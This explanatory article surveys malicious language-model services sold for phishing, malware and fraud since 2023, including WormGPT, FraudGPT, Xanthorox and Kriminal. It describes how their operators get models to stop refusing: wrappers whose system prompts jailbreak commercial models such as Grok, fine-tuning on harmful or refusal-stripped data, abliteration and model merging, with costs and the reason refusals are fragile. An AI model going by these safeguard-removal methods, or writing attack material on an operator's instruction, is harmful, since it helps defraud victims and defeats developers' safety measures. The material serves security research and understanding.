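# Malicious large language models built for phishing, malware and fraud

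## What is a malicious language model?

A malicious language model is an AI system that writes text or code and is offered to others as a tool for crime. They have been on the market since 2023, mostly as chatbots that will write phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords, money or access) and malware (harmful software), both of which ChatGPT and its competitors decline to write. Kriminal, a subscription service of 2026, is typical. It runs on the ordinary web, where Google indexes it, and its operators promise "The AI that answers everything. No filters, no guardrails." It has a limited free tier and paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. Subscribers get a mode for writing attack code and can order dossiers on people, compiled from public sources, for 55 to 90 cents each. The most expensive plan adds four chatbot characters, including one for tracing and laundering money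 and another for inventing false identities.

These details come from ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*. ThreatDown sells security software, so it has some interest in making criminals' tools look formidable, but its main finding makes Kriminal look less so. The operators had advertised Kriminal on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", meaning that the model was their own. ThreatDown read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers, with Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main engine for all chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its character and name its model, it answered Grok 4. The code lists versions of Grok 3, which shows how unreliable a chatbot's account of itself can be. ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive and relies on the code.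 SecureWorld (2026), in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reported the finding on 19 August and also noted that the operators rent their model from the industry they claim to bypass.

The way developers make language models helps explain why criminals rent a model rather than build one, and how a model that normally refuses to help them ends up doing so.

### How a chatbot learns to answer, and to refuse

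A large language model (LLM) is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. In pretraining, developers feed it text and compare each prediction with the word that actually followed. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right word. For example, if the model has seen "please find the invoice" and the next word is "attached", the penalty is about 0.1 if it gave "attached" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing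 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost largely explains why the people behind Kriminal rent a model instead of training their own.

The penalty does not depend on whether the text is decent. The internet contains fraudulent emails as well as advice on spotting them, and the model learns to continue both unless developers filter the material first. The base model, which is the model that pretraining produces, is also bad at conversation. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

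Post-training turns this into an assistant. One part is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse. Developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals and reward the model for refusing, and the model then also refuses many harmful requests that were not in its training. A model that has learned to follow its developer's norms in this way is called aligned. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, distinguishes alignment, which comes from training, from guardrails, which are additional checks that run while someone is using the system, such as a filter that blocks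 a harmful answer before it reaches the user.

Refusal is a learned behavior, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Training a model to refuse to write a fraudulent email does not by itself remove its ability to write one.

### Who controls the weights

Developers release their models in two main ways. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it, and the developer cannot take the release back. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access over the internet through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the developer's computers and receive an answer. These developers can filter what goes in and out, and can close a customer's account. Closed models are more capable on average; Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight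 models lag by about a year.

Many legitimate businesses build services on a commercial model through its API. An online shop that wants a chatbot writes a system prompt instead of training its own model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that goes before every conversation and might describe the shop's returns policy and the tone to take. The shop sends each customer's question to the model along with these instructions. A service of this kind is called a wrapper. Criminals can build wrappers too, but they need a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals. A jailbreak is input that gets an aligned model to answer what it would normally decline. Someone who holds the weights can instead use fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals as well as instil them.

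### Three things under one name

A malicious service is any chatbot or tool offered for crime, whatever model produces its answers. That model is the service's backend. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, used a similar definition when they collected 212 examples between February and September 2023, some commercial products and others free public projects. Typically, a provider took a commercial model's API or an uncensored model, put it behind a website or on a platform that hosts chatbots, and advertised it on underground forums. Customers paid and typed in their requests.

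This definition leaves the backend open, and journalists and security firms use "malicious LLM" for three rather different arrangements.

The term "malicious language model" fits best when someone has trained a model on criminal material. The creator and seller of WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023, claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, on data about malware. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats the seller's claim and adds that the data allegedly included phishing templates and descriptions of software exploits. GPT-J is a base model, so it had no trained refusals to remove.

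Unit 42 uses the term "malicious LLM" only for models whose makers remove the safety measures during training or fine-tuning. It gives two later products as examples: WormGPT 4, on sale from September 2025, and KawaiiGPT, which is free. Unit 42's evidence does not show that either product meets this definition. It reports that the developers of WormGPT 4 will not say whether they trained a model or jailbreak someone else's, and it leaves open whether KawaiiGPT is custom-built, as its author claims.

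An uncensored model does not refuse requests, either because someone removed the refusals or because nobody trained them in. It need not have been trained on any more criminal text than ChatGPT was. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched for uncensored models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. They could not install and test hundreds of thousands of models, so they mapped which models derived from which others and from which training data, and used a small set of known cases to infer which of the rest were uncensored. They classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models on their map as uncensored, and tests on a random sample of 84 of these confirmed the label for every one.

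The number is less alarming than it looks because it includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral that came without safety measures of this sort and has over 19 million downloads. The total also includes models fine-tuned on deliberately harmful text, so there is no sharp line between an uncensored model and the kind of model WormGPT is supposed to be.

Kriminal is a wrapper, meaning that its operator has not altered the underlying model. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes another, a "WormGPT" that an account named keanu posted on the crime forum BreachForums in February 2025. Researchers judged it to be a wrapper on Grok, with a system prompt that told the model to bypass its own guardrails. The first WormGPT went on sale before xAI had released Grok, so the two had little in common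 beyond the name. Wrappers seem to be the most common arrangement. Lin and colleagues found in 2023 that most malicious services steered an existing model with prompts and did no fine-tuning. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that the market at the end of 2025 centred on jailbreaks sold as a service, with few genuinely independent models.

The three are hard for a buyer to tell apart. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, Markovic (2026) reports on Luciferus, a subscription service that the security firm Sophos found on a hacking forum and judged capable of generating malware. The word "uncensored" in the headline could equally describe a fine-tuned model, a downloaded one or a well-disguised wrapper.

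### Misaligned with whom?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it tends to act against human intentions, values or norms. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues gives roughly this definition and adds that the humans in question may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. Whether a malicious service counts as misaligned depends on which group is meant. When a Kriminal subscriber asks for a fake invoice and gets a good one, the system has done what its user and operators wanted. It has also done what xAI's safeguards exist to prevent, and it has helped to rob somebody. The system is therefore aligned with its user but misaligned with xAI, the backend's developer, and with society.

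A downloaded model is a little different, because a criminal who fine-tunes it becomes a developer too, and gets the model they intended. The original developer's wishes may remain only in the licence terms. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found uncensored models running behind public web applications, at least a quarter of them in breach of the licence.

"Deliberately misaligned" is a reasonable name for these models, as long as "deliberately" refers to the people involved. The model itself need not have a hostile goal, though some of the products sound as if they do. When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program that locks a victim's files, the reply included the remark "This is silent, fast, and brutal — just how I like it." KawaiiGPT provides similar material with a cute greeting and a smiling emoji. A few lines of system prompt can give a model either tone, so neither is evidence of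 a goal.

The more familiar worry about misalignment is that a model will act against its maker's wishes, whereas a malicious service does what its operator wants. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025), a survey, lists phishing, malware and disinformation under misuse by malicious actors. Under a separate heading, it covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) whose learned goals differ from what the user intended, or which deceive people and pursue hidden objectives that safety training fails to remove.

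Better methods for making a model do what its maker intends would help with an agent that departs from those intentions, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who controls the training. They might even make the criminal's model more dependable.

### The crimes in question

Most phishing goes out in bulk, but spear phishing targets a particular person and uses details about them. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a colleague, manager or supplier to obtain a payment, for instance by asking the accounts department to pay an invoice into a new bank account. This fraud may require only a plausible email, without malware or a suspicious link, so a machine that writes fluent prose in any style interests the criminals who commit it.

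Malware comes in many kinds, of which these matter most here:

- Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them.
- A remote access trojan looks like harmless software and gives an outsider control of the computer.
- A wiper destroys data, with no offer to restore it.
- Spyware collects passwords and other private information and sends them to the attacker.
- A worm copies itself from one computer to the next.

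Ransomware, remote access trojans and wipers all figure among the features that Cisco Talos found in advertisements for criminal chatbots.

### Uncensored does not mean criminal

People have many lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse requests. A novelist may need a convincing murderer, and many adults use chatbots for erotic role-play that mainstream products decline. In a 2025 study of 188 AI applications on the web, Lin and colleagues found 52 that ran on uncensored models. Role-play and storytelling were prominent uses, along with general uncensored chat, help with hacking and the writing of malicious code. The study classes sexual role-play and storytelling as "cybercriminal activities", alongside malicious code, which is far too broad. Some of the material involved the sexual abuse of children, which is a grave matter and a crime in many countries. But erotic fiction about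 adults is legal in much of the world, so the 52 applications should not all be counted as criminal services.

Security testing is the harder case because the lawful product and the criminal one can be identical. Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. They write phishing emails and attack scripts that an aligned model may refuse to supply. The makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, an uncensored model, market it to security teams for both offensive and defensive work. Cisco Talos reports that it readily writes phishing emails and is also popular with cybercriminals.

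The absence of ethical guardrails cannot distinguish a threat from a research tool, because the research tool WhiteRabbitNeo has none either. Unit 42 suggests that often only this absence and the developer's intent separate the two. The owner's permission makes a penetration test lawful, and inspecting the model cannot reveal whether the user has it. A model's label is no better guide, since KawaiiGPT's web page advertises penetration testing, yet Unit 42 easily got it to write a phishing email from a fake bank and a ransom note.

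## Which malicious models have been sold since 2023?

More than a dozen malicious services have gone on sale since mid-2023. Their sellers advertise on crime forums (HackForums and BreachForums in English, Exploit and XSS mainly in Russian), on the messaging app Telegram, on ordinary websites and on Tor, a network that hides where a site is and who visits it. Most of what is known about these products comes from the advertisements. Sellers seldom announce that they have stopped selling, so the table's last column gives only the latest status that a researcher or journalist has reported.

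| Product | First offered | Form of offer | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | 28 June 2023 | Subscription through forums and Telegram | Closed 8 August 2023 |
| FraudGPT | 22 July 2023 | Subscription through forums and Telegram | First Telegram ads gone in August 2023; name in use, June 2026 |
| DarkBARD, DarkBERT | 27 July 2023 | Subscription through Telegram | Ads gone in August 2023; DarkBERT name back in 2024 |
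| WolfGPT, XXXGPT, Evil-GPT | 28 July to 9 August 2023 | Telegram and forum posts | Names still in circulation, June 2026 |
| Xanthorox | Spring 2025 | Discord, then a web store | On sale, June 2026 |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free download | Available, June 2026 |
| WormGPT 4 | About 27 September 2025 | Website and Telegram | On sale, late 2025 |
| DIG AI | Identified 29 September 2025 | Tor site, no account needed | Running, late 2025 |
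| APEX AI | 12 April 2026 | Software to run oneself; also a hosted subscription | On sale, mid-2026 |
| MessiahGPT | First half of 2026 | Website and Telegram, with free queries | Live, mid-2026 |
| DarkGPT | Name in use since March 2023 | Telegram bot, with free queries | Live, mid-2026 |
| Kriminal | By May 2026 | Public website | Live, August 2026 |
| Luciferus | 24 August 2026 | Forum advertisement and website | On sale, September 2026 |

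### The original WormGPT

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, a HackForums user with the handle Last announced that he was developing a chatbot without restrictions. *Hype vs. Reality*, by Trend Micro researchers Sancho and Ciancaglini, lists his aims as fast and stable replies, unlimited length, no censorship and a strong emphasis on privacy. He put the chatbot, WormGPT, on sale on 28 June, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, so accounts that date the launch to July, when the press noticed it, are slightly late. His advertisement described an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He also claimed that it supported several models and remembered earlier parts of a conversation.

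On 14 July an account named Laste advertised WormGPT on Exploit, including a "v2" that supposedly had better privacy and formatting. The security company Trustwave examined the advertisement but had no access to either version, and could not rule out that the screenshots were fake. SlashNext, which sells email protection, tested WormGPT that month by asking for an email that would convince an employee to pay a false invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". More than a hundred news outlets then covered the product, according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026).

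Cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs traced Last through an old forum nickname to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, and interviewed him for Krebs on Security (2023). Last had been selling malware on HackForums since at least August 2022, including a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes. Morais said that other programmers had done about two thirds of the work on WormGPT, and that it had used the GPT-J model since its launch, though he would not discuss where its models came from. He said anyone who tried WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". In his view, its distinguishing feature was a large dataset.

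Morais had advertised a chatbot with no guardrails, but within six weeks he said he was adding some, mainly because of what people were saying about it. He told Krebs that WormGPT now refused to discuss murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He was also working on a block for business email compromise, which so far left most such emails incomplete. At the end of July the operators told their Telegram subscribers, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (a black-hat hacker is one who breaks the law). That same month, Last assured a user of Exploit that malware written by WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. Krebs had only Morais's word for the new limits, and if they existed, they evidently didn't cover a good deal of malware.

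Krebs published the interview on 8 August 2023, and Last stopped selling WormGPT the same day. In his closing message, Last blamed bad publicity. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) also cites pressure from law enforcement as a reason, but names no police action.

### FraudGPT and the summer of imitators

On 22 July 2023, with WormGPT in the news, someone began advertising AI services on a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel. The first posts, which Sancho and Ciancaglini collected, did not name a product. They claimed that the service had more than 3,000 successful users and could do many things, including writing malicious code, building phishing websites and finding places to buy stolen card details. Five days later the channel was selling FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT, as well as a DarkGPT for a single lifetime payment. The administrator claimed to be only a reseller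 and never clearly explained how the products differed.

FraudGPT became the best known of the four. Trustwave found it on several dark-web boards, where the seller promised undetectable malware, phishing pages, help finding leaks and vulnerabilities, and hacking lessons. A demonstration video showed it producing a fake bank page and fraudulent text messages. Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* names the promoter as CanadianKingpin12, who presented FraudGPT as WormGPT's successor. Forum moderators kept deleting the sales threads for breaking their rules, which pushed the seller towards Telegram. In August the advertisements disappeared from Cashflow Cartel as well.

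The four products probably did not exist in the form advertised. Sancho and Ciancaglini point out that WormGPT had taken a team months to develop, whereas this seller produced four systems in a week. For FraudGPT, they could find promotional material and the seller's own videos, but no proof that it worked. A security company had already used the name DarkBERT for a research model trained on text from the dark web. Some observers suspected that WormGPT and FraudGPT had the same makers because their features and marketing were so alike, but this is weak evidence because many sellers were copying the same advertisement that summer.

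FraudGPT's later history is unclear. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported that Trend Micro classed it among potential scams, with many claims and no demonstration. In June 2026, Rapid7 called it a staple of the underground economy, used for every stage of a fraud from the fake website to the scam script, and reproduced FraudGPT's own website. But Rapid7 describes no test of the product and does not connect its current operators with CanadianKingpin12, so the name may now belong to a different product.

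There is even less evidence of the other imitators. On 28 July, an Arabic-language post on Telegram introduced WolfGPT as "outclassing both WormGPT and ChatGPT", but Sancho and Ciancaglini could find only a screenshot and some possibly unrelated code. XXXGPT appeared on XSS a day later. Its seller claimed to have five experts building customised bots, but no customer commented. On 9 August, the day after WormGPT closed, a BreachForums user offered Evil-GPT as a replacement, priced at ten dollars. Someone who said they had tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI API key, which suggests it was a wrapper around ChatGPT.

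According to SOCRadar, this wave of tools declined as buyers made plainly illegal requests and many of the tools responded with ChatGPT-style disclaimers. Forum members started threads denouncing the sellers. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that new entrants such as EscapeGPT, BlackHatGPT and LoopGPT were services for jailbreaking existing chatbots.

### WormGPT after its maker

After Morais withdrew, anyone could use the well-known WormGPT name. Sancho and Ciancaglini report in *Surging Hype* that by mid-2024 criminal shops were selling an "original" WormGPT, an "advanced" second version and an "ultimate" third, without specifying how they differed. DarkBERT was also back. Both WormGPT and DarkBERT came with an optional "Siri kit", which the researchers took to mean voice control. Sellers advertised two new products, DarkGemini and TorGPT, as able to handle pictures as well as text, and took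 their names from Google's chatbot and the Tor network.

In October 2024, an account named xzin0vich posted another WormGPT on BreachForums, four months before keanu's version. Like keanu's, it ran on someone else's model. By then, the name was also in use on the open web, where SOCRadar found two sites with pricing pages and no verifiable link to Morais. In 2026, SOCRadar's researchers bought access from a site using the name. A Telegram bot took the order, a human operator with poor English collected the cryptocurrency, and the service was working within about an hour. It complied with requests for malware and a phishing page, though SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best".

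The operators of another site were looking for investors and told visitors that 147 people had already put more than $3 million into a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". Trend Micro was still trying to check that figure when it reported the site. It also found several Telegram channels using the name, and several chatbots on FlowGPT, a public platform for sharing them.

WormGPT 4 is the best documented of the later versions. It is called just WormGPT on its website; the number comes from its Telegram channel, and Unit 42 adopted it to distinguish this product from the others. The sellers began a campaign around 27 September 2025 on Telegram and on forums such as DarknetArmy. They offered a free trial, subscriptions, a lifetime plan and the full source code, and promised "an AI without boundaries". Unit 42 got it to write a ransom note as well as the file-locking program, which gives some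 support to the claim that it answers criminal requests. The idea that it continues Morais's work lacks such support. Unit 42 writes of a resurgence of WormGPT, but Trend Micro considers it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services descends from the original. "WormGPT" has become a generic term for a chatbot that will help with crime, so buyers can't tell from the name which model they will get.

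### Xanthorox, KawaiiGPT and DIG AI

The operator of Xanthorox chose a name of his own after his partnership with one of the groups using the WormGPT name failed, according to an investigative post that Trend Micro cites. In April 2025, security blogs began to describe Xanthorox as the subject of rumors on dark-web forums, and some called it the first AI built from scratch for crime.

Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* found that the developer of Xanthorox operated openly. He had a page on GitHub (a website where programmers share code), a Gmail address, a public YouTube channel "Just for Fun", a Telegram channel about his progress and a Discord server where customers could pay. He claimed that Xanthorox could produce deepfakes, phishing emails, malware and ransomware. In one of his recordings, someone asks it how to make a nuclear bomb in a basement, and it replies that they will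 need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The recording is good advertising, but textbooks contain the same information.

The seller of Xanthorox changed how he described it as it drew publicity. In March 2025 he wrote that the work was for "educational purposes". In April the attention frightened him and he called it a proof of concept. Soon afterwards he posted screenshots of payments and opened a polished online store for what he now called "Evil AI", quoting SlashNext's warning about Xanthorox as a recommendation. By then he had sold at least 13 subscriptions.

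Experts disagreed about how much Xanthorox mattered. Yael Kishon of the threat-intelligence company KELA told Scientific American that her team had seen no discussion of it on other crime forums. Casey Ellis, who founded the security platform Bugcrowd, was more impressed because it seemed to have components that checked one another's work, which earlier criminal chatbots lacked. Neither had performance data, because the magazine could find none beyond the developer's claims and recordings. Trend Micro later examined the chatbot closely and concluded that it almost certainly did not run on the seller's own machines, despite his insistence that it did. By then he was also offering a coding agent, a program that customers install to carry out programming work instead of only answering questions. Rapid7, which still listed Xanthorox's prices in June 2026, considers it ambitiously marketed and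 warns against treating it as proven.

Researchers first identified KawaiiGPT in July 2025. Anyone can download it from GitHub. Unit 42 had it running on most versions of Linux in under five minutes, and AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* notes that it also works on Android phones. Its creator posts weekly reports on Telegram, where users swap tips and request features. Trend Micro disputes his claim to have a custom model. Rapid7 sees little technical sophistication in KawaiiGPT and thinks its importance is social, because a free and friendly tool makes crime look easy and low-risk to beginners.

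DIG AI is available through the Tor browser and requires no account. The security company Resecurity identified it on 29 September 2025 and described it in Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), an article written in the company's own voice. DIG AI's creator, who uses the alias Pitch, promoted it on an underground marketplace that he runs. Banners for it also appeared on other markets that deal in drugs and stolen payment data, which suggests an audience well beyond hackers.

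Resecurity tested DIG AI with terms related to explosives, drugs, fraud and other restricted subjects. It reports that the service produced malicious scripts, including some that install backdoors in vulnerable web applications, and that it can help create child sexual abuse images. Some of the more demanding programming tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity takes as a sign of limited computing power. The company also says that DIG AI quickly became popular with organised crime and that use rose over the winter holidays, but it gives no numbers for either claim, so the evidence that many criminals use the service is weaker than the evidence that it works.

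### 2026: attack plans and new brands

At least four new brands attracted attention between the end of 2025 and the following September. This does not fit well with Trend Micro's view at the end of 2025 that the market was settling down, with new brands no longer appearing every week and a handful of sellers having lasted for some time. Some of the newer tools also do more than a chatbot. Rapid7 singles out BruteForceAI, which uses a language model to analyse login forms and then carries out the password attack itself, with fewer and better-aimed attempts.

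APEX AI is, as advertised, the most ambitious of these products. On 12 April 2026 a seller named ApexDev advertised it on XSS as an unrestricted AI system, according to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026). Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an offer by Shadowx007 on another forum, DarkForums. The customer supposedly enters a target organisation's internet address and receives a complete, prioritised attack plan that ends in ransomware, with the commands for each step. The software also has a mode for penetration testers that produces checklists instead. The seller's sample output lists an exposed server, a known flaw in the target's remote-access software and a recently appointed security chief who might fall for a phishing email.

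Trellix could not verify that APEX AI does any of this reliably, but it calls the service "nation-state-grade" in a heading, which closely repeats the seller's pitch. ApexDev was also selling subscriptions on Exploit to a hosted APEX-AI, which Trellix thinks is probably the successor to the DarkForums product. His claims there were more modest. He told buyers that it was ordinary artificial intelligence, that it would work "for you, not instead of you", and that anyone hoping to get a finished virus from one prompt should look elsewhere. As a demonstration, he published a working attack program for a known flaw in the file-compression software WinRAR and said APEX-AI had written it. He did not release the source code, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the AI wrote.

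The DarkForums version is advertised as running on the buyer's own computer. If it does, no AI company can close the buyer's account, and the software will keep working even if the seller disappears. WormGPT's customers, by contrast, lost access when Morais shut the service down.

Trellix also found MessiahGPT, which has a public website and a Telegram community and is advertised on BreachForums. Visitors get 50 free queries without registering. The operator claims to have trained the model from scratch on unrestricted manuals, leaked documents and dark-web archives, and says it has 128 "experts", or sub-networks, 16 of which process each piece of text. He lists uses ranging from ransomware and phishing kits to explosives and planning physical attacks. Trellix states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbroken commercial model but concedes that it cannot check the technical claims.

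There are reasons to doubt the operator's claims about MessiahGPT. He calls it the first model trained with no ethical constraints, but GPT-J, WormGPT's supposed backend, was also trained without them. He also compares it with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, which all date from 2024. A seller who had really trained a competitive model in 2026 would presumably compare it with newer ones.

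A HackForums user claimed to be developing a tool called DarkGPT in March 2023, and Cashflow Cartel sold one under the same name that July. In 2026 Trellix found a third DarkGPT in Russian-language Telegram channels, where a bot answers three questions for free, then asks for payment. Its sellers promise malicious code, custom hacking scripts and an assistant available around the clock. No public evidence links the three. Trellix infers from the repeated advertisements that the Telegram version still earns enough to be worth promoting, but this is weak evidence because reposting a message on Telegram costs almost nothing.

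Kriminal was online by May 2026 and is the least like a product sold on a closed forum. Apart from the subject matter, its site resembles a software start-up's, with a status page, a list of updates and a checkout that takes cryptocurrency. ThreatDown found that customers can also run code in the browser, search the live web and connect Kriminal to ordinary programming tools. The most expensive plan includes four characters called Phantom, Architect, Oracle and Wraith. The site's code describes them as agents, but ThreatDown does not report testing how much they do by themselves.

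A user named Optimus_Prime advertised Luciferus on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. He had joined in April and had published 21 posts. According to Markovic's report on Sophos's research, he claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters and offered private versions trained on the buyer's own data. Sophos could not verify any of the claims about performance or privacy. It asked the cheapest tier for a simple remote access trojan and received source code with an explanation in Russian, but did not run the code. The seller calls the tiers Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness on the forum, but Junior, Middle and Pro on the website, which lists different prices and omits the private version.

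Sellers have therefore moved only partly into the open. Morais was already selling through Telegram in 2023, and three years later the seller of Luciferus still chose a Russian-language crime forum, even though he had a website. The clearer change is that buyers no longer need a forum, because they can find Kriminal, MessiahGPT and several WormGPTs with a web search.

Many criminals may now be skipping these products. ReliaQuest, reviewing dark-web forums in 2026, found that users mostly discussed leading commercial models, uncensored open-weight models and small models, and discussed branded criminal models less often than before. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) goes further, stating that attackers now write malicious code and phishing campaigns mostly on their own private systems. It is unclear how Flashpoint could measure this, since it says defenders have little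 view of those systems. But a shift toward private systems is plausible, and a criminal who downloads a model for personal use has no reason to advertise it.

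## How is a language model turned to malicious ends?

Criminals who want to sell a malicious chatbot, or just use one themselves, need a model that will not refuse their requests. They can give an existing model different instructions without changing its weights, or they can change the weights. Published research describes four ways to change them: fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on examples with the refusals removed, suppressing refusals inside the model, and merging the model with one that already lacks refusals. All four are easiest with an open-weight model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, though the developer can inspect the training examples. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment that removed a closed model's safeguards this way.

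### Instructions alone

The easiest method is to write a system prompt describing a lawless assistant, which makes lawless answers more likely. The operator only has to write the prompt and connect a website to an API. Customers get the full ability of the underlying model, which may be a leading commercial one. However, if the model is aligned, the prompt has to work as a jailbreak. The supplier can also retrain the model or cut the operator off.

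An operator who starts from an uncensored model avoids this problem and may need only instructions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 public programs on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. In the hacking tools and malware generators, the malicious part came from the prompts, the connected tools and the interface, with no further change to the model. The count of 411 is approximate because a language model classified the programs and the researchers did not check its accuracy by hand.

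### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log *p* for each word, but applies it to a chosen set of requests and answers. Usually only the words of the answer count. For a request *x* and an example answer made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the penalty is

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the next word of the example, given the request and the words so far. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so *L* is −log of the probability of the whole answer. Lowering *L* makes the example answer more likely, whether or not that answer is kind, true or legal.

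Suppose an aligned model, asked to write an email from a fake bank, begins its answer with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Dear" 2% of the time. If the answer in a training example begins with "Dear", the penalty for that word is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. Training that raises the probability of "Dear" to 0.9 cuts the penalty to about 0.1. It also lowers the probability of "Sorry" to at most 0.1, because the probabilities must add up to one. This removes most of the refusals, even though no training example mentioned refusing. A developer who wants the model to refuse can use the same training method with a polite refusal as the example answer.

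In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of bad answers, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. For twelve of the sets, they also trained another copy of each model on good answers to the same questions, with the same objective and settings. Most of the models trained on bad answers then behaved worse on unrelated subjects, while those trained on good answers hardly changed.

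### Harmful examples and missing refusals

Training on harmful examples can make a model willing to write scam emails or malware and also teach it what they look like. The seller of the original WormGPT claimed to have trained it this way. Operators don't have to write the examples themselves. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content on Hugging Face. Language models had generated at least 55 of these, and at least 28 came from websites such as forums and role-play services.

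The alternative is to take an ordinary collection of conversations with an assistant, delete those in which the assistant refuses, and train on the rest. The remaining examples may all be harmless. A base model trained on them learns to hold a conversation but doesn't learn to refuse. An already aligned model may also refuse less often. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small amounts of harmless training data weakened a model's safety training. Lin and colleagues found 161 datasets of this kind. Of the uncensored models they could trace to particular training data, 454 were trained on harmful examples and 183 on data with the refusals removed.

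Both methods are cheap and cost about the same. Few developers retrain a whole model. Of 562 models whose makers described the technique, 523 were made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. One team removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another needed a hundred examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly everything it had previously refused.

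The loss of quality depends considerably on the examples and the model. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 percentage points in the worst-affected model and by almost nothing in the least affected. Scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions held up better, so a customer would probably notice the incoherence first. On those tests, six of the eight models stayed within two points of their original scores, and the other two lost about six or seven.

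### Changing the weights without training

Another method, known as abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the internal activity that leads to a refusal, and needs no retraining.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that making an uncensored model was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. According to NPR, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 uncensored models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs dates the change to the release of an automated tool in late 2025. Counting all methods, developers published about 89 new uncensored models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards.

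The method reduces a model's quality only slightly, at least on the general tests in the earlier studies that Sokhansanj reviews. But it is less thorough than NPR's headline suggests. When Lin and colleagues put harmful questions to a sample of models altered this way, about a third of the answers still contained a refusal.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them. It requires no training examples, and a developer can use it to join a model that reasons well to one that does not refuse. The merged model's willingness to answer tends to fall between those of the original models. Lin and colleagues describe a merged model that answered 58% of harmful questions, while the two original models had answered 85% and 47%. Merging can therefore carry over a model's tendency not to refuse, but someone must first have made an uncensored model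 by another method.

### Why refusals go more easily than knowledge

Refusal is a single learned behavior that covers thousands of different requests, and the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model will refuse. This makes refusal fragile, and the arithmetic of fine-tuning helps explain why. For each word in an example, training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. In the fake bank email, this factor is 0.98 for "Dear", but only 0.05 for a later word that the model might already give a probability of 0.95. Most of the correction therefore affects the choice between complying and refusing, since the model could already write the rest of the email.

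Knowledge that a model lacks can't simply be switched on. If a model has never learned how a particular piece of software fails, it gives the important words a low probability throughout its answer, and teaching it about one flaw may help it little with another.

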